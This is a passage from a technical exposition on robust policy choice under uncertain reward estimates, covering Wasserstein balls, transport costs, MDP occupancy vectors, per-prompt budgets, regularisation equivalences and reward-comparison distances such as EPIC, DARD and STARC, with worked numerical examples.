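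In the ℓ2 row, the policy puts probability a on A and 1 − a on B. Its worst-case value is 0.8 + 0.2a − 0.5√(a² + (1 − a)²), which peaks at a ≈ 0.65. C gets no probability because even its estimated reward, 0.2, is below the 0.56 that this mix of A and B earns in the worst case.

The minimax theorem gives another way to check the last column. By this theorem, the best worst-case value stays the same if the adversary moves first and the decision maker then picks the best remaining option. The adversary then does best by pushing the highest rewards down to a common level μ, as low as the radius allows. Under ℓ1 this takes (1.0 − μ) + (0.8 − μ) = 0.5, so μ = 0.65. Under ℓ2 it takes (1.0 − μ)² + (0.8 − μ)² = 0.25, so μ ≈ 0.56. Under ℓ∞ it takes 1.0 − μ = 0.5, so μ = 0.5.

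All three costs lead to the same choice when the decision maker has to pick a single option. A policy that puts all its probability on one option has a dual norm of one under each cost, so the worst case lowers the expected reward of every such policy by δ, and A is still the best choice. With these norms, robustness changes the choice only by making the policy randomise.

### Why the largest ball changes nothing

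At equal radius, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. With three options and δ = 0.5, their volumes are about 0.17, 0.52 and 1.00. The largest ball does not produce the most cautious policy, since the ℓ∞ policy simply maximizes the estimated reward.

The ℓ∞ penalty is δ(π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ), which equals δ for every policy because probabilities sum to one. Subtracting the same number from every policy's value cannot change which policy is best. The ℓ∞ ball contains errors that lower only A's reward, such as (−0.5, 0, 0), but it also contains the error that lowers every reward by 0.5. That error is at least as bad for every policy, so the worst case never penalizes A more than the other options.

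The effect of a ball on the choice thus depends on how much the penalty varies between policies, which may have little to do with the size of the ball. (The ℓ∞ cost is neutral only for worst-case value. It does affect the choice when the decision maker minimises worst-case regret.)

### Equal radii are not equal ambiguity

A radius of 0.5 allows very different amounts of error under the three norms, so the guarantees in the table (0.65 under ℓ1, 0.56 under ℓ2 and 0.50 under ℓ∞) don't show that the ℓ1 ball is best. A ball just large enough to allow an error of 0.3 in every reward at once needs a radius of 0.9 under ℓ1, about 0.52 under ℓ2 and 0.3 under ℓ∞.

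| Transport cost | Radius needed | Best policy | Worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 0.90 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.45 |
| ℓ2 | 0.52 | about (0.64, 0.36, 0) | 0.55 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.30 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.70 |

The ranking of the guarantees has reversed. The ℓ1 ball now has to be so large that it also allows an error of 0.9 in a single reward, which the ℓ∞ ball rules out. The policies, however, have hardly changed.

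The gap between these norms widens as the number of options grows. If each of n rewards is off by 0.1, the error has length 0.1n under ℓ1, 0.1√n under ℓ2 and 0.1 under ℓ∞. For 100 responses, that is 10, 1 and 0.1. Wang and colleagues use the ℓ1 norm, so they treat the radius as proportional to the number of possible responses and scale it down when they work with a small sample of them. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2, a radius from one problem is therefore a poor guide to the right radius for a problem with a different number of options.

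### Costs that reflect the quality of the estimate

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms charge the same price for an error in any of the rewards. Often the decision maker knows better, because some options have many ratings and others only a few. The Mahalanobis norm takes this into account by measuring each error in units of its standard error σᵢ:

‖v‖ = √( (v₁/σ₁)² + … + (vₙ/σₙ)² )

Moves are cheap where the estimate is poor and expensive where it is good. To find the dual norm, write each error as vᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. The constraint ‖v‖ ≤ 1 then says that u has ℓ2 length at most one, and ⟨π, v⟩ becomes the sum of σᵢπᵢuᵢ. Its maximum is the ℓ2 length of the vector with entries σᵢπᵢ:

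‖π‖_* = √( (σ₁π₁)² + … + (σₙπₙ)² )

The penalty now falls mainly on probability that the policy gives to poorly measured options.

Suppose the standard errors in the three-option example are (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), so that A has the highest estimate but also by far the least reliable one. The radius is now measured in standard errors, so δ = 0.5 allows a shift of half a standard error. Always choosing A has a worst-case value of 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70, and always choosing B has 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.75. The best policy is about (0.17, 0.83, 0), with a worst-case value of 0.77. Against this policy, the adversary lowers A by about 0.23 and B by only 0.03, even though the policy picks B about five times as often.

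The radius also has a statistical interpretation. If the errors were independent and normal with these standard errors, a policy fixed in advance would have a true expected reward above its worst-case value with a probability of about 69%, because that is the chance that a normal variable is no more than half a standard deviation below its mean. At δ = 1.64 the probability would be 95%. All of this relies on the standard errors being right. If the estimate for B is also poor but its reported standard error is still 0.1, the ball moves the policy towards B without justification.

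Errors in different rewards can also be correlated, as when a reward model overrates all long answers. The full Mahalanobis norm accounts for this with a covariance matrix Σ, and the dual norm becomes √(πᵀΣπ). If all three standard errors are one and the errors are uncorrelated, the dual norm is the ℓ2 norm, and at δ = 0.5 the policy is again about (0.65, 0.35, 0). If the errors in A and B have a correlation above 0.6 and C's error is unrelated to either, the best policy is to choose A every time, because mixing A and B gives little protection when their errors tend to occur together. As the correlation between all three errors approaches one, the penalty approaches the same constant for every policy, as under the ℓ∞ norm.

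A covariance matrix can shape the ball to reflect disagreement within an ensemble, which a fixed norm ignores. Take the two reward models from the earlier example, with reward vectors (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 1.0, 0.2). Their mean is (0.8, 0.9, 0.2), and they differ from it by (0.2, −0.1, 0) in opposite directions. With the covariance of these two vectors as Σ, the penalty is δ|0.2π₁ − 0.1π₂|. This is zero when B is twice as likely as A, and for any radius above 1/3 the best policy is (1/3, 2/3, 0), which earns about 0.87 under either model. But the two models agree on C, so C has zero variance and its reward stays fixed at any radius, as it does in a Kullback–Leibler ball. Adding a small constant to each variance in Σ allows C's reward to vary, but it introduces another parameter to choose.

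Wang and colleagues analyse a weighted version of the ℓ1 norm with a similar purpose. Each error is weighted by μᵢ, the share of the reward model's training data that covers option i, so errors on rarely seen options count for little. The dual norm is the largest ratio πᵢ/μᵢ, which is high when a policy chooses an option far more often than it appears in the data. If the data covered the three options in shares of (0.10, 0.45, 0.45), a radius of 0.1 would give a policy of about (0.18, 0.82, 0). This is nearly the same policy as with the standard errors, although the weights here require only counts of data.

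### What happens at very large radii

As the radius grows, the penalty eventually outweighs the estimate. Let u be the uniform policy. Its advantage over another policy π is

V(u) − V(π) = ⟨u − π, r̂⟩ + δ(‖π‖_* − ‖u‖_*)

The first term does not depend on the radius δ. If the transport cost is ℓ1 or ℓ2, the uniform policy has a strictly smaller dual norm than any other policy, so the second term grows without limit as δ increases, and π eventually has a lower worst-case value than the uniform policy. Under ℓ∞ the second term is always zero, so the estimate alone determines which policy has the higher worst-case value at every radius.

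| Radius | Best policy under ℓ1 | Best policy under ℓ2 | Best policy under ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.65, 0.35, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.43, 0.37, 0.19) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 10 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.35, 0.34, 0.31) | (1, 0, 0) |

Under ℓ1, the policy changes in jumps. It adds B at a radius of 0.2 and C at 1.4, and is exactly uniform from then on. Under ℓ2, it approaches uniformity but never reaches it. Under both costs, the guaranteed value is low by the time the policy is nearly uniform. At a radius of 2 under ℓ1, the best worst-case value is zero, which is less than C's estimated reward.

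The result is familiar from finance. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, consider an investor who divides a fixed sum among N assets without knowing the distribution of their losses. The investor minimises the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball around a prior distribution. For a broad class of risk measures, they show that ambiguity adds to the risk at most a constant times the radius times the dual norm of the portfolio weights, and that some distribution in the ball attains this bound. Equal weights minimise the dual norm, so the best portfolio tends to equal weights as the radius grows. Expected reward is the simplest case, with a constant of one.

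Pflug and colleagues use the result to explain why equal weighting does so well in practice, though they do not recommend it in general. They cite a comparison by DeMiguel and co-authors in which none of the more elaborate portfolio models consistently beat it, and they attribute this to the models' reliance on inaccurate distributions of returns. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove a similar limit for ℓp transport costs when returns can take any value. Their theorem covers every finite p but not ℓ∞, where the penalty is the same for every portfolio without short positions.

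Equal weights are the limit only under certain conditions, one of which is that the decision maker must put all the probability on options with uncertain rewards. *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization* (Carassus and Wiesel, 2023) shows that, for investors with a concave utility function and fairly general constraints, the best strategy tends to the permitted strategy with the smallest norm. This means equal weights if the investor must hold a minimum total amount of risky assets, but investing nothing if the investor may stay out of the market.

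The same happens with rewards if there is a safe option. If we add an option D to the example, with a reward known to be exactly zero, the best policy moves entirely to D once the worst-case value of the best mixture of A, B and C falls below zero. This happens at a radius of 2.0 under ℓ1, about 1.3 under ℓ2 and 1.0 under ℓ∞. So even the ℓ∞ ball can change the choice when one of the rewards is certain.

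*even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the result of Pflug and colleagues to charitable donations and reaches a different conclusion about inaction. The post treats doing nothing as one of N options, which receives only a 1/N share if its consequences are as ambiguous as those of the others. Both conclusions follow from the same mathematics but rest on different assumptions about whether the value of doing nothing is known.

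The second condition, which the post also notes, is that the options are about equally ambiguous. Under a Mahalanobis cost with uncorrelated errors, the limiting policy gives each option a probability proportional to 1/σᵢ². With standard errors of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), these probabilities are about (0.01, 0.49, 0.49), so the policy almost never chooses A and chooses C as often as B. However, C gets positive probability only when the radius reaches about 6 standard errors, and a decision maker who uses a radius that large is ignoring strong evidence that B is better. Under Wang and colleagues' cost, which weights by data coverage, the limiting policy is μ, so a very cautious policy copies the distribution of the training data.

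The last condition is that rewards can fall without limit. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) treats returns that each have a known minimum and maximum. Once the radius is large enough, the ball contains every distribution within those limits, and the best portfolio holds only the asset with the highest minimum. Suppose the minimum rewards for A, B and C are −1, 0 and 0.1. At an ℓ1 radius of 2.9 or more, the best policy always chooses C and guarantees 0.1, while the uniform policy guarantees only −0.3. If all the options share the same minimum, as on a common rating scale, every policy has the same worst-case value at a large enough radius, so that value cannot be used to choose between them.

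### Learning the transport cost from data

So far the decision maker has chosen the transport cost. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead estimate it from data. They study classification, using a ball around a set of labelled examples. They build on an earlier result that the worst-case loss of logistic regression over such a ball equals the average loss plus δ times a dual norm of the coefficients. The coefficients therefore have the same role as the policy above.

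Blanchet and colleagues learn the transport cost from two kinds of pairs: nearby examples with the same label, which should be close, and examples with different labels, which should be far apart. A standard metric-learning procedure finds the Mahalanobis norm that minimizes the total squared distance within the same-label pairs while keeping the total for the different-label pairs above a fixed level. They use this norm as the transport cost and choose the radius by cross-validation.

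If only the first of two features affects the label, the learned norm assigns a high transport cost to moves along the first feature and a low one to moves along the second. The adversary can then shift the second feature a long way, so any weight the classifier gives that feature incurs a large penalty. This reproduces adaptive regularisation, a known technique that penalises each coefficient at its own rate.

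Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on six small classification problems, with 20 to 150 training examples each and 200 random splits of the data. The learned cost gave a lower average test loss than ℓ1-penalised logistic regression on all six. Accuracy rose on four, in one case from 81.1% to 88.7%, and fell slightly on the other two. By their theory, this baseline is also a robust method, with an ℓ∞ transport cost. They did not compare the learned cost with an ordinary ℓ2 cost, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning the cost and how much from moving away from ℓ∞.

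A learned cost can be wrong, particularly with so few examples. *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) therefore uses robust optimisation to calibrate the cost as well, before defining the ball with it.

The classification method does not apply directly to balls around rewards. Metric learning needs many labelled points, and a developer with one reward model has only one reward vector for each prompt. The classification method also assigns a low transport cost to moves along features that do not help predict the label, whereas a reward ball should assign a low cost to moves where the reward estimate is unreliable. The closest counterpart would be to estimate a covariance matrix by refitting the reward model on resampled comparisons. But every refit would use comparisons from the same raters, so the covariance would not reflect a bias that all of them share,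 and the resulting transport cost would be high for that error when it should be low.

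## Decisions over many states or prompts

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for sequences of decisions in which each choice affects which situations arise later. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities for the next state. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards. In what follows, the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain.

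### Occupancy vectors

The three-option example becomes an MDP if A, B and C are three ways of running a machine for one step, with estimated rewards (1.0, 0.8, 0.2). B and C leave the machine in working order. A damages it, so the next step is spent on a repair with zero reward, after which the machine works again. The machine starts in working order, and γ = 0.9.

The occupancy vector x has one entry for each state-action pair, equal to the discounted number of times the policy uses that pair. A policy that always chooses B does so at every step, so its entry for B is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy that always chooses A alternates between A and repairs, with entries of about 5.26 and 4.74. Collecting the rewards by state-action pair instead of by time step gives

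return = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) = ⟨x, r⟩

Always choosing B returns 8.0 and always choosing A returns 5.26, so B is now the better option even though A has the higher reward per step.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy vector. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability p₀ of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all state-action pairs:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a), for every state s′

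where the last sum runs over all pairs (s, a). Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that these linear equations, together with x ≥ 0, describe exactly the vectors that policies can produce, including policies that remember everything that has happened. Dividing each entry x(s, a) by the total for its state gives a policy that looks only at the current state and has the same occupancy vector. Since the return depends on the policy only through x, memory adds nothing, even when the rewards are uncertain.

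This assumes that the policy cannot observe its rewards. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A policy that cannot observe its rewards can guarantee an expected reward of only ½ per step, or 5 in total at γ = 0.9. A policy that observes them can try an action at random and then stick with whichever action has reward 1, which raises the expected total to 9.5. The advantage disappears if the set of possible reward vectors is convex, because the true rewards could then be (½, ½), and observing them would not help. A Wasserstein ball around a point mass on r̂ includes a point mass on every vector within δ of r̂. These vectors form a convex set, so observing the rewards does not improve the guarantee there either.

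### The robust problem as a conic program

Because the return is an inner product, the dual-norm argument carries over with x in place of π. Ruan and colleagues state the result as an optimisation problem:

maximise ⟨x, r̄₀⟩ − δ‖x‖_* over all x that satisfy the flow equations

where r̄₀ is the mean of the centre. Their proof does not go through mean vectors. It uses Gao and Kleywegt's duality result, in which the adversary pays a price λ for each unit of transport. If λ is below ‖x‖_*, moving the rewards against x lowers the return by more than the move costs, so the adversary gains without limit by moving further. If λ is at least ‖x‖_*, no move is worth its price, and the adversary leaves the centre alone. The worst-case return is then the largest value of ⟨x, r̄₀⟩ − λδ over the prices λ ≥ ‖x‖_*, and the lowest such price gives the largest value.

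This is a conic program with linear constraints and a norm in the objective. It reduces to a linear program under an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ cost and to a second-order cone program under ℓ2, and standard software solves both. Ruan and colleagues used their own algorithm to solve a broader model, which also limits the risk of low returns, for 160 states and 160 actions in just under three minutes. Reversing the sign of the penalty gives the best case over the ball. They suggest this for a decision maker who wants to explore, but it makes the problem nonconvex.

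In the machine example, an ℓ1 cost with δ = 0.5 subtracts half of the largest entry of x from the estimated return. Always choosing B guarantees 8.0 − 5.0 = 3.0. The best robust policy splits evenly between A and B whenever the machine works. Its entries are 3.45 each for A and B and 3.10 for repairs, giving an estimated return of 6.21 and a guarantee of 4.48. Its estimated return is 1.79 lower than that of always choosing B, but it depends less on any single reward.

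An ℓ∞ cost still changes nothing. Adding up the flow equations over all states gives

Σ x(s, a) = 1 + γ Σ x(s, a)

so the entries of every occupancy vector sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, δ/(1 − γ), and always choosing B is still the best policy. The exception is a process that can end early, with a reward known to be zero from then on. The penalty is then δ times the discounted number of steps before the end, so an ℓ∞ ball favours policies that finish sooner.

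### One budget or one for each state

A single ball around the whole reward vector gives the adversary one budget, which it can spend in any state. The alternative is a separate budget of δ for each state. The worst-case loss then adds up over the states:

loss = δ Σₛ x(s) ‖π(·|s)‖_*

where x(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s, and π(·|s) is the list of action probabilities there. With separate ℓ1 budgets of 0.5 in the machine example, the adversary can make repairs costly as well as lowering the reward of A or B. The even split now guarantees only 2.93, against 3.0 for always choosing B, so the robust policy goes back to B.

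Separate budgets make the problem easier to solve. The penalty δ‖π(·|s)‖_* acts like a charge on each visit to s, so the best worst-case value V(s) of starting in each state satisfies a version of the usual Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over π(·|s) of { Σₐ π(a|s) [ r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ] − δ‖π(·|s)‖_* }

where the inner sum runs over the next states s′. The best choice in a state depends on what may happen later, but not on where the process began.

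With one budget for all states, the best choice can depend on the starting state. Grand-Clément shows this with two states and a single step, in which an unknown number t between 0 and 1 sets the rewards in both states. In state 1, the better action gives a reward of 1 − t. In state 2, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. If the process always starts in state 2, the safe action is best. If it is equally likely to start in either state, the best policy in state 2 takes the risky action half the time. This guarantees an expected reward of 0.25, compared with 0 for playing safe, because the risky action's reward is high exactly when the reward in state 1 is low. Separate reward sets would let t differ between the states, so the risky action would no longer offset low rewards in state 1.

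Grand-Clément stresses that both versions remain tractable for reasonable reward sets because the return is linear in the rewards. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, so robustness to uncertain transitions usually requires a separate set for each state.

### Budgets across prompts

A language model answering prompts can be treated as a one-step MDP, where the state is the prompt and the action is a complete response. Let wᵢ be the probability of prompt i, vᵢ the error in its reward vector, and mᵢ the largest probability that the policy gives to any response to it. With an ℓ1 cost, three budgets are possible.

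| Budget | Limit on the errors | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One for the whole reward vector | Σ ‖vᵢ‖₁ ≤ δ | δ × largest wᵢmᵢ |
| Separate for each prompt | ‖vᵢ‖₁ ≤ δ for every i | δ × Σ wᵢmᵢ |
| Average over prompts | Σ wᵢ‖vᵢ‖₁ ≤ δ | δ × largest mᵢ |

In one example, there are 100 equally likely prompts and δ = 0.5. The estimates on 99 of the prompts are those of the three-option example, and the estimates on the last one are (1.0, −1.0, −1.0). Under separate budgets, the best policy splits evenly between A and B on each of the 99 prompts and always gives the first response on the last one. Its loss under these budgets is 0.25 on each of the 99 prompts and 0.5 on the last one, for an average of 0.2525.

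With an average budget, the loss is 0.5. The adversary has 100 × 0.5 = 50 units in total. The policy always gives the same response to the last prompt, so a unit used there lowers expected reward twice as much as a unit used elsewhere. The adversary therefore uses all 50 units on that response, which lowers the response's reward from 1.0 to −49.

No ordinary rating scale allows a reward of −49. If no reward could fall by more than 2, the adversary would put 2 units of error on the last prompt and 48 on the others, for a loss of (2 + 24)/100 = 0.26. Limiting the root-mean-square error across prompts instead of the average error has a similar effect, giving a loss of δ√(Σ wᵢmᵢ²), or about 0.254. The large gap between 0.2525 and 0.5 therefore arises because the adversary can concentrate error on one prompt without limit, and each added unit uses no more of the budget than the last.

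The average budget also changes which policy is best. Only the largest mᵢ matters, so the best policy caps every response probability at 0.5, even on the last prompt, where the estimates are clearest. This raises the guarantee from 0.401 to 0.641, but on that prompt the policy now gives a response with an estimated reward of −1.0 half the time, although the better response has an estimate 2.0 higher.

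A budget of 0.5 for the whole reward vector causes a loss of only 0.005, because each prompt makes up 1% of the traffic. To match the average budget, its radius would have to grow with the number of prompts, and here a radius of 50 matches it exactly. The two budgets differ when some prompts are more common than others. With one budget for the whole vector, the adversary favors common prompts, since errors there do more damage. With an average budget, errors on common prompts also use more of the budget, which cancels this advantage.

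### Solving one prompt at a time

Wang and colleagues use a separate budget for each prompt, so the problem splits by prompt. For a fixed policy, the adversary's choice on one prompt does not limit its choices on other prompts or change the damage there. If the policy can also use any response probabilities on each prompt, the decision maker's problem splits in the same way. They prove that a policy is then optimal overall exactly when it is optimal on every prompt, apart from prompts that have probability zero. Their proof is for regret, but the same argument works for worst-case value. The 100-prompt case becomes 100 small problems, of which 99 are identical. Under an average budget the problem does not split this way, because error used on one prompt is no longer available for another.

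A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it cannot choose its response probabilities freely on each one and may be unable to use the best policy on all of them at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the prompt-by-prompt solution as a target for the network to approximate. The adversary's problem still separates by prompt, since the penalty on each prompt depends only on the response probabilities for that prompt. A training algorithm can therefore compute the penalty one prompt at a time.

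In an extreme case, a network cannot distinguish the three-option prompt from the one with estimates (1.0, −1.0, −1.0), so it has to use the same probabilities for both. If the two prompts are equally common, the best shared policy always gives the first response, because hedging would lose too much on the other prompt. This lowers the guarantee on the three-option prompt from 0.65 to 0.50.

### Robustness as policy regularisation

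Reinforcement learning often adds a penalty on the policy for reasons unrelated to uncertain rewards. For example, an entropy bonus keeps the policy random enough to explore, and a KL penalty keeps it close to a reference policy. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that guarding against a set of reward errors is equivalent to maximising the estimated return minus a penalty. The penalty is the set's support function, which is the largest inner product between the policy and any vector in the set. For a norm ball in each state, this is the term δ‖π(·|s)‖_* in the Bellman equation above. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm for MDPs, therefore converges as fast on these robust problems as on ordinary ones. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) deals with reward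 sets that link the states, where the penalty applies to the visit frequencies x instead of the action probabilities.

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Derman and Mannor, 2020) gave an earlier, weaker result for uncertain transitions. It placed a Wasserstein ball around estimated transition models and showed that the average estimated value minus a penalty is a lower bound on the worst-case value, but did not show that the two are equal.

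The equivalence also holds from a penalty to a reward set. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain et al., 2021) shows that a regularised policy maximises the ordinary return for a particular worst-case reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans et al., 2022) derives the worst-case rewards for KL penalties and a wider family of divergences, with the entropy bonus as a special case. In the table, v(a) is how much the estimate for action a is too high, π₀ is the reference policy, and τ is the strength of the penalty.

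| Penalty on the policy in a state | Errors it guards against |
| --- | --- |
| δ × largest action probability | Σ \|v(a)\| ≤ δ (ℓ1 ball) |
| δ × ℓ2 norm of the policy | √(Σ v(a)²) ≤ δ (ℓ2 ball) |
| The constant δ | \|v(a)\| ≤ δ for every a (ℓ∞ ball) |
| τ KL(π ‖ π₀) | Σ π₀(a) exp(v(a)/τ) ≤ 1 |
| −τ × entropy of π | Σ exp(v(a)/τ) ≤ 1 |

For the KL penalty, the worst error is v(a) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)). It lowers the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of those it takes less often. In the original three-option choice, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.5, the best policy is about (0.53, 0.36, 0.11). The worst error lowers A by 0.24 and B by 0.04 and raises C by 0.56, which leaves all three rewards at 0.76. Brekelmans and colleagues prove more generally that, at the best regularised policy, the worst error for each action equals its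 advantage, which is the action's value minus the value of the state. In the example, the regularised policy maximises the worst-case reward, as Husain and colleagues show, but so does every other policy, because that reward is the same for all three options.

The entropy bonus leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, because the two differ only by a constant. But with two or more actions, the reward set for the entropy bonus does not contain the estimate r̂, because if every v(a) is zero, the sum in the last row equals the number of actions, which is more than one. The objective is therefore not a lower bound on the return under r̂. Brekelmans and colleagues discuss plots by Eysenbach and Levine which suggest that entropy-regularised policies are not robust to the reward they were trained on, and that a stronger penalty may make this worse.

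The set for the KL penalty does contain r̂, but it excludes every reward function that gives the reference policy less expected reward than r̂ does. This is because the exponential function is convex, so the condition in the table implies that the average of v under π₀ is at most zero. If a reward model overrates everything that the reference policy tends to produce, the true reward therefore lies outside the set, however strong the penalty. A norm ball around r̂ includes such errors, up to its radius.

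## Distances that ignore differences with no effect on choice

A reward model that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount still ranks them correctly, but a norm ball needs a larger radius to include this error. Researchers who compare learned reward functions have developed distances that ignore such differences. These distances work as transport costs for some objectives but make others meaningless.

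### Reward functions that rank policies alike

For a single choice, two reward vectors rank all policies in the same order exactly when one equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's expected reward by that number, and adding a constant to every reward raises every expected reward by that constant, because probabilities sum to one. For example, let r̂ = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2). The vector 2r̂ + 0.5 = (2.5, 2.1, 0.9) ranks policies as r̂ does, although its ℓ1 distance from r̂ is 3.5. The vector (0.89, 0.91, 0.2) is 0.22 away from r̂ but makes B the best option.

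In a Markov decision process, more changes are harmless. Potential-based shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel, apart from one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Shaping therefore changes the return only by the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, in which every state has potential −c/(1 − γ).

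In the machine example, suppose the potential is 1 when the machine is damaged and 0 when it works. The reward for A then rises from 1.0 to 1.9, and the reward for a repair falls from 0 to −1. Always choosing A still returns 5.26 × 1.9 − 4.74 × 1 = 5.26, and no other policy's return changes either. The ℓ1 distance between the two reward vectors is 1.9, almost four times the radius of 0.5 used earlier.

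*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) builds on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that any addition to the reward other than shaping changes the optimal policies for some reward function and some transition probabilities. When the transition probabilities are known, an action's reward can also rise for some next states and fall for others without changing the optimal policies, as long as the average stays the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the result that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive rescaling and this kind of redistribution.

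### What comparisons leave open

Bradley–Terry comparisons determine only the differences between rewards on the same prompt. If a developer adds 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracts 2 from the reward of every response to another, the reward model fits the comparisons just as well. The fitting procedure therefore determines the level of the learned reward on each prompt. A plain norm counts errors in that level, although no amount of comparison data could reveal them.

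The scale of the rewards is different. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what several kinds of data leave undetermined even in unlimited quantities. Noisy comparisons of the Bradley–Terry kind reveal how far apart two rewards are, provided the noise level β is known. For comparisons of whole trajectories, this leaves open only shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of transitions that can never occur. (Raters of language models compare responses only within a prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant.)

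Perfectly consistent raters would reveal less than noisy ones, because they would show only which trajectory is better and not by how much. Doubling all the rewards would not change their choices. The same problem arises if β is unknown, since doubling both β and the rewards leaves every preference probability unchanged. The paper acknowledges that the result for noisy raters also depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

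### How EPIC works

Developers usually test a learned reward function by training a policy on it and checking how well the policy performs. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to compare two reward functions directly. EPIC is a pseudometric, which behaves like a distance except that two different reward functions can be at distance zero.

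EPIC first removes shaping by converting each reward function R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′), but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts this average, so the two effects cancel. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

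The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change ρ, so it doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If a policy is optimal for R₂ but the true reward is R₁, its regret is at most

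16K ‖R₁‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where K is large if the optimal policies for R₁ and R₂ often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any transition probabilities. A large EPIC distance, however, does not imply high regret. In an environment where actions make no difference, for example, every policy has zero regret under any reward function.

### How DARD works

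To be independent of the environment, EPIC has to evaluate rewards on transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis et al., 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function is not trained on anything similar, so its value for such a transition is arbitrary.

Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the structure of EPIC but draws the next states from a model of the environment:

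C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The transitions in the last term, from S′ to S″, may still be impossible, but they are much closer to real ones than those that EPIC uses. The second step is the same correlation as before.

In a simulated robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward function learned by regression with one learned from preferences. Policies trained on the first had an average return of 82.3, and policies trained on the second had 32.8. On transitions from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward function was slightly smaller for the preference-based function (0.165) than for the regression-based one (0.182), so EPIC ranked them in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. DARD becomes unreliable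 when nearby transitions all have almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound.

### How STARC works

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions, computed in three steps. First, a linear map removes shaping and redistribution across next states from each reward function. Dividing each result by its norm then removes scale. Finally, a metric such as the ℓ2 distance compares the two standardised reward functions.

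One such linear map fixes any policy, computes its value function V under R, and sets

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where S′ follows the true transition probabilities. This is the advantage of taking action a once and following the fixed policy afterwards. In the machine example, with always choosing B as the fixed policy, a working machine is worth 8.0 and a damaged one 7.2. The standard form for A is 1.0 − 8.0 + 0.9 × 7.2 = −0.52, so damaging the machine costs more than A's higher reward is worth. For the shaped rewards, the damaged machine is worth 6.2, and A has 1.9 − 8.0 + 0.9 × 6.2 = −0.52 again.

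The three-option example has only one state, and with uniform choices of action all three methods standardise a reward vector by subtracting its mean. For r̂ and the shifted and rescaled copy, STARC with the ℓ2 norm gives the following.

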